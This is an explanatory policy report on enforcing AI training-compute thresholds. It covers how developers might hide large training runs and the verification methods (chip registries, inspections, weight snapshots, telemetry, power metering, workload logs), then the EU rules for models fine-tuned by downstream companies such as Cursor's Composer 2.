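Rahman concludes that, unless regulators combine several countermeasures, a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold by using hardware that no registration rule covers, though at extra cost. This conclusion comes from a simulation that extrapolates well beyond published experiments, and Rahman considers the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain. Some of the simulation's assumptions also favour the evader, such as an unlimited supply of good training data. Even so, regulators shouldn't rely on distance between sites to prevent large training runs.

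### Registration by speed and by memory

One response is to make owners register much smaller clusters. Rahman starts from the strictest proposal so far, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a limit about 6,000 times lower than the one in the 2024 US draft.

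Both proposals measure clusters only by speed, which determines how long training takes. A site's memory limits how large a model it can train without help from other sites, because its chips must hold the model and a large amount of intermediate data during training. The ratio of memory to speed varies between chip types, so a cluster can stay below a speed limit and still have room for a much larger model than the rule's drafters expected.

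Rahman therefore recommends a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Owners would have to register any cluster that exceeded either limit. Ordinary research workstations and single servers would stay below the memory limit. Rahman estimates that the second limit would force an evader to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a secret 10²⁵ FLOP model by roughly 50%. The extra cost alone would probably not stop anyone already prepared to break the law. The number of sites matters more, because each one needs staff, electricity and a supplier.

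A low limit is harder to enforce because the regulator has to look for unregistered clusters in many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. For facilities above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Most of those buildings would be irrelevant, because most data-centre computing has nothing to do with AI.

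### Tracking the chips themselves

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and doubt that inspectors could reliably find such a site if a government wanted to hide it. Chip production is much easier to monitor because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, three companies supply their high-bandwidth memory, and one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines the factories need.

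A registry would record each chip when it leaves the factory and every later transfer until its owner scraps it. Rahman expects a registry to be especially effective against training across many sites, because such training wastes computation and so takes more chips. The weakness is again the existing stock of untracked chips. Experiments have shown that one run can combine different types of chip, so a developer could add these old chips to new, tracked ones.

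Owners could also report a false location, so many proposals add a technical check. In a ping-based check, trusted servers send a signal to the chip and time its reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Tavenner reports that CSET researchers compared five kinds of location check and judged that only ping-based checks and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In their simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did, though the researchers say that pings also have serious limitations.

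Sources disagree about whether the industry could introduce such checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in the proposed US Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says the company's representatives told him it could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

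In November, lawmakers were negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of bills on chip sales to China, which committee members want included in the same act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The Chip Security Act would do little to help regulators total a developer's compute, even if it passed. The version that a House committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. A developer could keep all its chips in the United States and never come under it. A location check can help a regulator find a chip that is missing from the records, but it doesn't show how much work the chip has done or what it was used for.

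### Inspections, whistleblowers and purchase records

Inspectors can visit a site at short notice to check for undeclared chips. Rahman cites as a precedent the visits that the United States and Russia made to each other's nuclear facilities from 2011. An operator who knows the date of a visit in advance can move equipment. Rehman, who has no legal training, makes this objection to the Chip Security Act, which allows "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds another practice from nuclear inspection, checking a building's design for hidden rooms.

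Finding one site of a distributed run can lead inspectors to the others. But some training methods let a run continue after it loses a site, so Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

Inspectors first have to know which sites to visit. Satellites can detect the cooling equipment of large data centres, but smaller ones use cooling equipment like that of hospitals and supermarkets. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Four is a very small sample, and they note that intelligence agencies may do better. The 20,000 H100s in the example would draw about 20 megawatts, so satellites should find them if they were in a single building but might miss them if they were spread over several.

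A secret project's staff may be easier to find than its buildings. A developer with hundreds of sites needs people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report the project. Rahman suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Senate has passed a bill that would apply this model to illegal chip exports, and Rahman would extend it to unauthorised training. Such a programme needs no new hardware, so it would cover old chips from the first day.

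Investigators can also use financial records to find unreported chips. Tax and company auditors already examine large purchases, and a regulator with legal powers could demand invoices, leases and electricity contracts from a company it suspects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests also using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring. These records are useful because they come from outside the reporting scheme. If a developer has paid for 20,000 chips but reports the work of only 15,000, the regulator can ask about the other 5,000, which would not appear in logs from the reported chips.

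Rahman rates how well the main measures would work against private groups and against governments:

| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programme | High | Low |
| Registration by memory | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are Rahman's judgements, not measurements. Whistleblower programmes score low against governments because a foreign programme can hardly reach or protect people inside a state project. Rahman does not recommend limiting internet speeds or monitoring internet traffic. A capable developer could get around either measure, and both would affect many other users.

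### Does decentralised training end compute thresholds?

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a newsletter essay from shortly after OpenAI released its o1 models in 2024, argues that decentralised training may defeat compute thresholds. If data centres have to identify only customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, evaders can learn from the rule how much they can use at each facility without being identified. The essay adds that almost everyone in AI would benefit from better methods of decentralised training. Large companies want to combine sites because no single one has enough electricity, universities want to pool their few chips, and Chinese developers have to work around export controls. The essay also lists several technical doubts, including whether a single training run could use different types of chip. Later experiments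 have shown that it can.

The argument is strong against rules that apply to one facility or one customer at a time, but much weaker against the EU and California thresholds, which count the compute used for a model wherever the developer used it. The essay expresses little concern about the leading AI companies. The difficulty is with developers who conceal a run, and whether they succeed depends on how much they have to conceal.

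Rahman estimates that a secret training run at the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would require several billion dollars of hardware, and considers purchases on this scale easy to detect when private companies make them in market economies. Using fewer chips for longer makes the operation smaller, but also gives informants and inspectors more time to discover it. At the EU threshold, Rahman's estimate is only tens of millions of dollars, which many companies could afford. A government could pay for either run, and has more power than a company to keep its employees quiet.

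If regulators lower their thresholds to keep pace with more efficient algorithms, the hidden training projects they have to find become smaller and cheaper each year. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other parts of enforcement. Chip factories would still be few, and regulators could still monitor each known chip. So scale, cost and staffing are good reasons to doubt that private developers could secretly train models above today's highest thresholds, but they probably don't rule out secret training by governments or above much lower thresholds.

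### What a chip census would have to establish

A regulator can trust a recorded total only if it knows how much computing could have happened elsewhere. Knowing this requires a census of chips, starting with how many exist. The draft treaty would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers.

The best public substitute is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which is based mainly on company revenues and analysts' estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it links 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. Another 1.12 million, excluding smuggled chips, belong to Chinese owners, and 3.36 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify who owns many of the chips in this last group, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

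The census would also have to record where each chip is and who uses it. Epoch AI does not track location in this data set, and a separate effort had identified the buildings for only about 15% of the chips. The owner is often not the developer, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. Nvidia's revenue figures don't reliably show who ends up with a chip, because Nvidia often counts a sale when it delivers to a company that assembles servers. The census would also have to establish which chips still work and which keep logs. An owner who reports a chip as scrapped would need to prove it, because the chip could otherwise stay in use outside the scheme.

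The total becomes unreliable if even a very small fraction of chips is missing. At 40% utilisation, about 28,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 105 days, and about 8,000 can do so in a year. If all 20.2 million chips were H100s, 8,000 would be one in 2,500. No estimate based on revenue is that precise, so the census would have to count individual chips, for example by serial number. Missing chips matter less if they are scattered among thousands of unconnected owners, but the regulator would need evidence of this.

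For countries that do not take part, even a perfect chip count gives only an upper limit on how much computation was done. If the 1.12 million chips with known Chinese owners performed like H100s, they could do about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 105 days, 40 times the American threshold. Many of them are slower models made to comply with export controls, but even at a tenth of the speed they could reach four times the threshold. The count would show that a developer there had enough chips for such a run, but not whether the run took place.

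## Linking chip records to a model and accounting for all chip time

Even if every chip took part and logged its work perfectly, the regulator would not know which model the work served. Seferis and Fist avoid this problem by adding up jobs by customer. To add them up by model, a verifier needs evidence of what each chip was working on. Without that evidence, the owner can account for all its chip time and show that too little is left over for a large undeclared run.

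### Snapshots of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes using the model's weights as that evidence. (Chinchilla is a language model DeepMind trained in 2022.) A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its weights into pieces, called shards, and put one on each chip. Each chip updates its shard after every training step, so its memory always holds a recent result of the run.

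Under Shavit's scheme, approved firmware briefly halts the chip at random moments and copies the shard to the developer's own storage. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could prepare for it. The firmware also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the shard, and either keeps it on the chip or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The hash does not reveal the weights, but if the developer later presented different weights, their hash would not match. Attestation shows that the chip ran firmware that takes these snapshots.

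A shard contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different training runs will almost never produce the same shard. A snapshot therefore ties a chip to a particular run, but the verifier still doesn't know what the rest of the model looks like or how long it had been trained.

### Checking the developer's account of a run

The developer has to explain each snapshot with a training transcript, which lists the run's settings, the training data in training order, and a series of checkpoints. The verifier can use a genuine transcript to calculate the training compute and confirm that the run would have produced the shard in the snapshot.

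Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. Shavit instead adapts "proof of learning", which other researchers published in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a model. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, trains from the earlier one on the listed data, and tests whether the result is close to the later one. The verifier can't require an exact match because small hardware differences make even honest repetitions diverge.

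The first stage in the example has a million steps, so a checkpoint every 1,000 steps divides it into 1,000 segments. Re-running ten of them takes 1% of the original compute, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If 5% of the segments are false, there is a 40% chance that a random sample of ten includes a false one. Checking sixty raises the chance to 95% but takes 6% of the original compute. To protect trade secrets, the segments would be re-run in a data centre that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. The verifier would learn only whether the transcript passed.

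A developer could also describe one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed. The verifier can regenerate those weights from the seed, and no short seed would produce a trained checkpoint, so a developer cannot pass one off as a fresh start.

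This may be the most useful part of the scheme for measuring cumulative compute, because it makes the developer show a model's whole history. But taken literally, it would rule out ordinary fine-tuning, which starts from trained weights. A workable version would let a transcript start from a checkpoint if it cited the transcript of the run that produced the checkpoint. If another company did the earlier training, that company would have to supply its transcript.

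Nobody yet has a reliable way to check transcripts, and Shavit leaves a secure method as an open problem. Researchers have fooled the early proof-of-learning tests. Shavit's problem is harder than the one those tests were designed for, because the cheater has the real transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost.

One promising idea is to make developers commit to their data and settings before training starts. It is not obvious how to extend this to reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its training data during training. This problem matters more now than in 2023 because developers use more of their compute for reinforcement learning.

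Developers would also have to keep a lot of records, including transcripts for small runs, because a snapshot does not show whether it came from a large run or a small one. Some AI chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit would exempt a share of chips from logging until there is a reliable way to recognise such work.

### How many chips to inspect

An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its attestation, but doing so would usually leave damage that an inspector could see. Shavit therefore proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips, checking each one's serial number, reading its stored hashes and looking for signs of tampering. To catch a violation, they need to find only one chip with a snapshot from a prohibited run.

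Suppose that n chips work on the run for t days, that the inspectors choose from M monitored chips, and that each chip takes f snapshots a day on average. The number of snapshots on a chip then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for events at random times, and the chance that a participating chip has at least one is 1 − e^(−ft). A randomly chosen chip took part in the run with probability n/M. The chance that one inspected chip reveals the run is therefore

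q = (n / M) × (1 − e^(−ft))

and the chance that at least one of s inspected chips does so is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^s

Shavit sets f at 0.1, or one snapshot every ten days. In the example's first stage, 20,000 chips running for 105 days would take about 210,000 snapshots, an average of 10.5 per chip. The chance that a given chip took none is about one in 36,000. If the owner has 100,000 chips in all, each inspected chip has a 20% chance of revealing the run, and inspecting 11 chips gives a 91% chance of finding it.

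A snapshot proves a violation only if the firmware took it after the model had passed the threshold. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, and suggests that a verifier who wants to catch smaller violations set the target at half the threshold. The three-stage model in the example exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP by only 8%. The last 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would still leave about 23,000 snapshots, but all of them would be on the second company's chips, so inspectors who visited only the first developer would find nothing wrong.

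Shavit calculates that if an owner has 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to examine 771 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. For a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 60 chips would be enough. Watching for 10²⁵ FLOP runs among 10 million chips worldwide, each faster than the H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. Shavit estimates that this would require roughly 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The workload grows in proportion to the number of chips, and Epoch AI already counts about twice as many as the 10 million Shavit assumed.

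### Why spreading a run over more chips does not help

When chips record operation counts, a developer can lower the count on every chip by spreading a run over more of them. But Shavit proves that when monitored chips record snapshots, using more of them for less time each cannot lower the chance of detection. This holds whether the chips work at the same time or one group takes over from another.

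The table applies the formula to the first stage of the example, assuming every snapshot is incriminating. Inspectors examine 50 chips from a pool of one million.

| Chips used | Days each | Chips with at least one snapshot | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 105 | 20,000 | 64% |
| 60,000 | 35 | 58,000 | 95% |
| 210,000 | 10 | 133,000 | 99.9% |

All three versions use 2.1 million chip-days, so the expected number of snapshots is 210,000 each time. When the developer uses few chips, most of the snapshots are duplicates on chips that already have one, and these add nothing to the chance of detection. Spreading the run puts the same number of snapshots on more chips. In the formula, this appears as the fact that (1 − e^(−ft))/t rises as t falls. (The published proof drops a logarithm from one derivative, but the result is correct.)

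In Shavit's calculations, using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even for a run 100 times as long, because inspectors make more rounds during a longer run. This requires them to keep sampling at the same rate throughout.

The theorem assumes that every chip in the run belongs to the pool that inspectors sample and has working firmware, so it does not cover chips that supply no records. It also assumes that chips keep their hashes until an inspection and that the verifier can recognise an incriminating snapshot, which depends on the unsolved problem of checking transcripts.

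Inspectors also have to sample from the chips of every owner who contributed to a run. If ten companies each lend a few chips and inspectors sample only one company, the chance of detection drops sharply. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one, which requires far more inspections and is probably feasible only for the largest runs.

The firmware is another weak point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand a determined state. Fixing this could mean replacing millions of chips, which is a good reason to look for methods that don't rely on the chips' own records.

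### Accounting for every chip-hour

A verifier can ask the owner to show that its chips were busy with other work, instead of searching for a prohibited run. The accounting has to be nearly complete, because a developer can get around almost any restriction on AI research by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*).

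The verifier first measures how many chip-hours were available, for example with sealed electricity meters on the servers. The owner then declares what each chip was doing, and the verifier re-runs samples of the declared work in a trusted data centre. The owner can also show that some chips could not have joined a large training run, whatever else they were doing. The verifier subtracts the chip-hours accounted for in these two ways from the total and checks whether the remaining hours would be enough for a violation.

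Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to rule out the use of chips for ordinary large-scale training. An owner could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Each group could still run a chatbot, because text needs little bandwidth, but it couldn't exchange updates with other groups fast enough for that kind of training. Inspectors could check the cabling and install cameras without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think this would take less than a year to set up.

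However, the limits might be too strict for services that handle images or video. Training methods that exchange less data also weaken the argument. Reinforcement learning weakens it further, because a group of chips that only runs a model can still generate the attempts that other chips train on.

Re-running a job can show that it took place, but not that it needed all the chip time the owner assigned to it. Training software often repeats calculations to avoid storing the results. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run declared as 10²⁵. This repetition is normal, but a verifier has no simple way to tell it from hidden work.

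*Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses a cautious solution, which is to assume that the developer ran each job as efficiently as anyone could. The job then explains only this much chip time:

Explained chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable utilisation)

This can make honest developers look suspicious. In the example, the first stage took about 50 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If the verifier thinks 50% was achievable, the declared work accounts for only 40 million of those hours. The other 10 million would be enough for 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU threshold, although the developer hid nothing. Verifiers could reduce these false alarms by helping developers become more efficient or by comparing each job's power use with the expected pattern.

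### What an unexplained 5% could do

How small the remainder has to be depends on the size of the cluster. If an owner of 100,000 H100s accounts for 95% of its chip time, the rest is equivalent to 5,000 chips running for a whole year, or about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. At 40% utilisation, they could perform

5,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷ = 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 63% of the American threshold and more than six times the EU's. At full peak speed, the same hours would give 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so utilisation would have to exceed about 63%, slightly above the usual range, to reach 10²⁶. If only 5% of chip time is unexplained, that just about rules out a secret 10²⁶ FLOP run that starts from scratch on this cluster and finishes within the year. Over two years at 40% utilisation, the unexplained 5% would be enough for a run of that size.

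| Unexplained share of 100,000 H100s | Possible compute in a year at 40% utilisation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 0.8% | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5% | 6.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 8% | 1 × 10²⁶ |

A rule on cumulative compute requires much more precise accounting, because the developer can continue training an existing model instead of starting from scratch. After its first two stages, the model in the example has used 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, all of it declared. It would reach the threshold with another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the cluster could supply in 0.3% of its time. The verifier should therefore compare the remainder with the gap between the threshold and the developer's largest existing model. If that model is just below the threshold, no realistic accounting would be precise enough.

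A similar problem arises when a developer combines unexplained time on known chips with work on hidden ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests leaving a buffer, for example by setting the limit for each at half the overall limit.

### Recognising training from telemetry

Verifiers could shrink the remainder if they could tell from outside whether a chip was training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tests this with nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. None of them reveals code, data or weights. The approach relies on the backward pass in training, which makes training a model on a token take about three times as many operations as running the model on it.

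The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, totalling about 117 chip-hours. 867 were training, 352 were inference (running a finished model), and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing and video processing. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised. Over five rounds, the researchers alternately devised new disguises and retrained the classifier to recognise them. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across the whole collection.

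An evader would probably use a disguise that the classifier had not seen, so overall accuracy is not the best guide to how well the classifier would do. The researchers therefore left out one family of disguises at a time, trained the classifier on the rest and tested it on the missing family. It recognised at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips. In the hardest cases, where the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, it recognised between 43% and 87%.

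These are good results for measurements that are so easy to collect, and the multi-chip result is especially encouraging because frontier training needs many chips. But the largest machines in the study had eight chips. Nobody has tested the classifier on a cluster of thousands of chips, where developers divide the work differently.

Even a low error rate would produce many false alarms in a large cluster. The classifier mislabeled about 3% of other work as training, so if 80,000 chips in a cluster of 100,000 were serving customers, it would wrongly flag about 2,400 of them at any moment. Monitoring for longer should clear many of these, unless some legitimate jobs consistently look like training.

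The method also needs counters that the owner cannot falsify, a secure channel for sending the readings and protection against someone replacing the classifier. It can identify only whether a chip is training, not which model it is training.

### What a power meter can rule out

A meter on the power cable can measure energy use without relying on the chip's own readings. Every operation uses energy, so total energy should put some limit on total computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how tight that limit is if the operator is trying to hide work. It defines β as the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter cannot exclude, divided by what the machine could do at full speed in the number format the operator declared. A β of 0.1 means that hidden computation equal to a tenth of that maximum could go undetected.

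The difficulty is that operations do not all cost the same energy. On an NVIDIA A100, the cost per operation varied by a factor of about 25 between settings. Even with the number format fixed, it varied by a factor of two, depending on the numbers being multiplied. The meter shows only the total, so the verifier has to allow for the possibility that the declared work was expensive. If it was in fact cheap, the difference is energy that hidden work could have used:

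Hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead) / lowest energy per hidden operation

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free. More declared work makes hidden work harder to detect but leaves less time for it, so the worst case is a partly busy machine, with declared work taking up 42% of capacity.

At that point, β is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a number format that runs faster than the declared one. The 1.16 figure is an upper bound that combines the worst value of every quantity, and real schedules may never reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of honest and cheating jobs that used the same total energy, and the cheating jobs hid up to 0.41 of a machine. A power meter alone is therefore a weak check, even if the true limit is well below 1.16.

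Extra information tightens the bound considerably:

| What the verifier adds, step by step | β |
|---|---|
| Meter and confirmed number format | 1.16 |
| Re-running the declared work, with the chip's clock speed known | 0.34 |
| Assuming that hidden work resembles two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 |
| Excluding the idle states of a cold chip | 0.059 |

No method for confirming the clock speed is ready for use, and without one, re-running the work leaves β at about 1. The 0.34 also depends on an assumed difference between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. The last two steps depend on limits on what the operator is hiding, and a meter cannot confirm those limits. All the figures hold only if the operator did the declared work.

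Kimpson and colleagues took their main measurements on one type of chip, using its built-in energy counter rather than an external meter. They do not extend the bound to a whole data centre. If their most favourable figure, 0.059, held for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, it would allow about 1.9 × 10²⁶ hidden operations in a year, nearly twice the American threshold. Power measurements would therefore not be sufficient by themselves, but they could still catch gross under-reporting and provide a check on other records.

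### A company-wide log of workloads

An auditor could start from the company's internal records, since the company already knows what its chips are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a single database covering all the compute a company uses. They want to slow AI development by shifting compute away from research that makes models more capable, which requires outsiders to know how a company divides its compute.

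Each entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the company would also record the code and data sets, along with any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer use, it would record the model, the amount of text processed and whether the results fed back into training. The company would then do the following:

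1. Convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours.
2. Sort the work into categories, using both AI and human reviewers, and separate research that improves capabilities from other research.
3. Estimate idle time, including spare chips, breakdowns and new equipment not yet in use.
4. Publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research.
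5. Have an outside auditor verify the result.

In an illustrative disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle. Idle time needs checking too, because an entry marked "idle" accounts for a chip-hour only if the chip did nothing during that hour.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. They base this figure on an analysis of possible attacks, not on a trial at a company. The remaining risks they list include deception by executives, work on outside compute, conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about, and research that staff put in the wrong category by mistake. They recommend publishing the disclosures first in the safety framework that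 California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or another channel with real liability.

An error of 6% would be good enough for their purpose, because an estimate that accurate easily distinguishes a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research from one that spends 20%. It is much less useful for a fixed threshold. If the error is a share of all the company's compute, then at 40% utilisation it amounts to about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year for a company with 100,000 H100s, and ten times as much for one with a million. The larger company's account could be accurate to within 6% and still leave out seven training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

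The log could still connect jobs to models, which meters and telemetry cannot do. As proposed, it does so only in part, because it requires the model to be recorded for customer use, internal use and monitoring, but not for research jobs. To calculate cumulative compute, an auditor would also need the log to record the checkpoint each training job started from and the one it produced. The auditor could then trace a model back through the company's records and add up the compute from every stage. If the first checkpoint came from another company, the auditor would need that company's log as well.

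## Repeated fine-tuning by different companies

A company's log of its own jobs stops being useful once the checkpoint leaves the company. If several companies train a model one after another, its cumulative compute is

Cₙ = C₀ + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

where C₀ is the first developer's compute and aₖ is the amount that the k-th later company adds. Each company can measure its own term, but the last one needs a figure from everybody before it to calculate the total. If one of them keeps its figure secret, the others add up only to a minimum.

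A regulator also has to add up compute along a single line of descent. If ten companies each start from the same checkpoint of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each add 10²⁴ FLOP of training, they produce ten models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, rather than one model of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. So the regulator has to know which checkpoint each company started from as well as how much training it did.

### A coding model with three companies behind it

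In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, released the coding model Composer 2. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor first continued the model's pre-training on a large body of data, mostly code. It then used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks in simulated versions of Cursor's product.

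After reports that Composer 2 was built on its model Kimi K2.5, Moonshot said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor accesses the model through a platform run by another company, Fireworks AI. Records of the computation behind Composer 2 may therefore be spread over three companies.

Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as writing that about a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from the base model, so Cursor added about three times as much as the base had used. For Composer 2.5, released in May, handyai (2026), in *Model Drop*, puts Cursor's share at 85%, or 5.7 times the base. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* lists the same Kimi checkpoint as the starting point, so the two models seem to be separate branches. In that case, the compute Cursor spent on Composer 2 does not count towards Composer 2.5.

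These figures are shares taken from brief, unaudited public statements, but they allow a rough calculation. Composer 2 exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if training its base model took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The base model, Kimi K2.5, uses 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token, so by the formula 6 × P × D, its training would have reached that amount after about 13 trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues note that developers have trained models on dozens of trillions of tokens, so Composer 2 could well be above the threshold.

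### What the EU counts as one model

The European Commission defines a model broadly because developers constantly compress, merge and retrain models, which makes it hard to say where one ends and the next begins. A model's lifecycle covers everything the provider, or someone working on its behalf, does to the model from the large pre-training run onwards. Throughout the lifecycle, the provider must count compute, keep one set of documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risks, keep assessing them.

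The phrase "on its behalf" can determine whether a threshold applies. Suppose every stage of the three-stage example used a tenth of the compute. The developer's model would have used 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the second company would add 1.2 × 10²⁴. If the second company is a contractor, the developer's model reaches 1.08 × 10²⁵ and the developer must notify the Commission. If it is independent, the developer's count stays below the threshold, even though the total compute is the same.

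Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface, where the customer supplies the data but never receives the weights. In these cases it can be unclear whether the developer or the customer modified the model. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

### The one-third criterion

A downstream modifier is a company or person, other than the original provider, who trains an existing model further. The AI Act recognises that modification can produce a new model but does not specify when the modifier becomes its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of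 such a change.

The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, so someone fine-tuning a large model would reach a fixed limit with much less data than someone fine-tuning a small one. The Commission also expects a modification above the one-third limit to involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright, and to change systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee.

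In July 2025 the Commission thought that few modifications would meet the criterion, and described it as mainly forward-looking. Eight months later, Composer 2 exceeded the one-third threshold about ninefold, if Robinson's figure is right. It would still exceed the threshold if the Commission left out some of Cursor's compute, such as part of the work of generating attempts in reinforcement learning, as long as more than a ninth of the compute counted. It is also unclear whether a model specialised in programming is general-purpose. The Commission treats code as text, but excludes models that can only do a narrow set of tasks.

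A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and published summary of training data cover only the data it used. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a Technology's Legal Edge post from the law firm DLA Piper, adds that these duties apply immediately, even if the original model has until August 2027 to comply.

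If the original model already has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too, so its new provider must notify the Commission and take on the other systemic-risk duties.

In the three-stage example, the second company adds 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a model trained with 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is 12.5% of the original compute, below the one-third criterion, so the company does not become a provider under that criterion. A company that used the same 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a general-purpose model from scratch would exceed the EU threshold and have to notify the Commission. The difference makes some sense because the original developer already has systemic-risk duties, but that developer may know nothing about the second company's training.

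### When nobody knows the original's compute

A modifier often won't know how much compute went into the original model. If it can't be expected to know and can't estimate the amount, the Commission replaces the original's compute with the relevant legal threshold. For an original with systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

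These substitutes are usually much stricter than the ordinary criterion. In the example, a third of the original model's compute is 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost ten times the substitute. If the second company knows how much compute the developer used, its own 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is far below the ordinary limit. If it can't find out, the same training is 3.6 times the substitute limit, and the company becomes a provider with systemic-risk duties.

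This gives modifiers a good reason to ask for the figure but gives the original provider no reason to supply it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) suggests that original providers will have to consider adding licence terms about modifications. Such terms could also require each company to pass on its compute total. Free and open-source models are a particular problem, because anyone can download and modify them. EU law normally requires providers to document training compute but exempts open-source models without systemic risk.

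### What changed from the April 2025 draft

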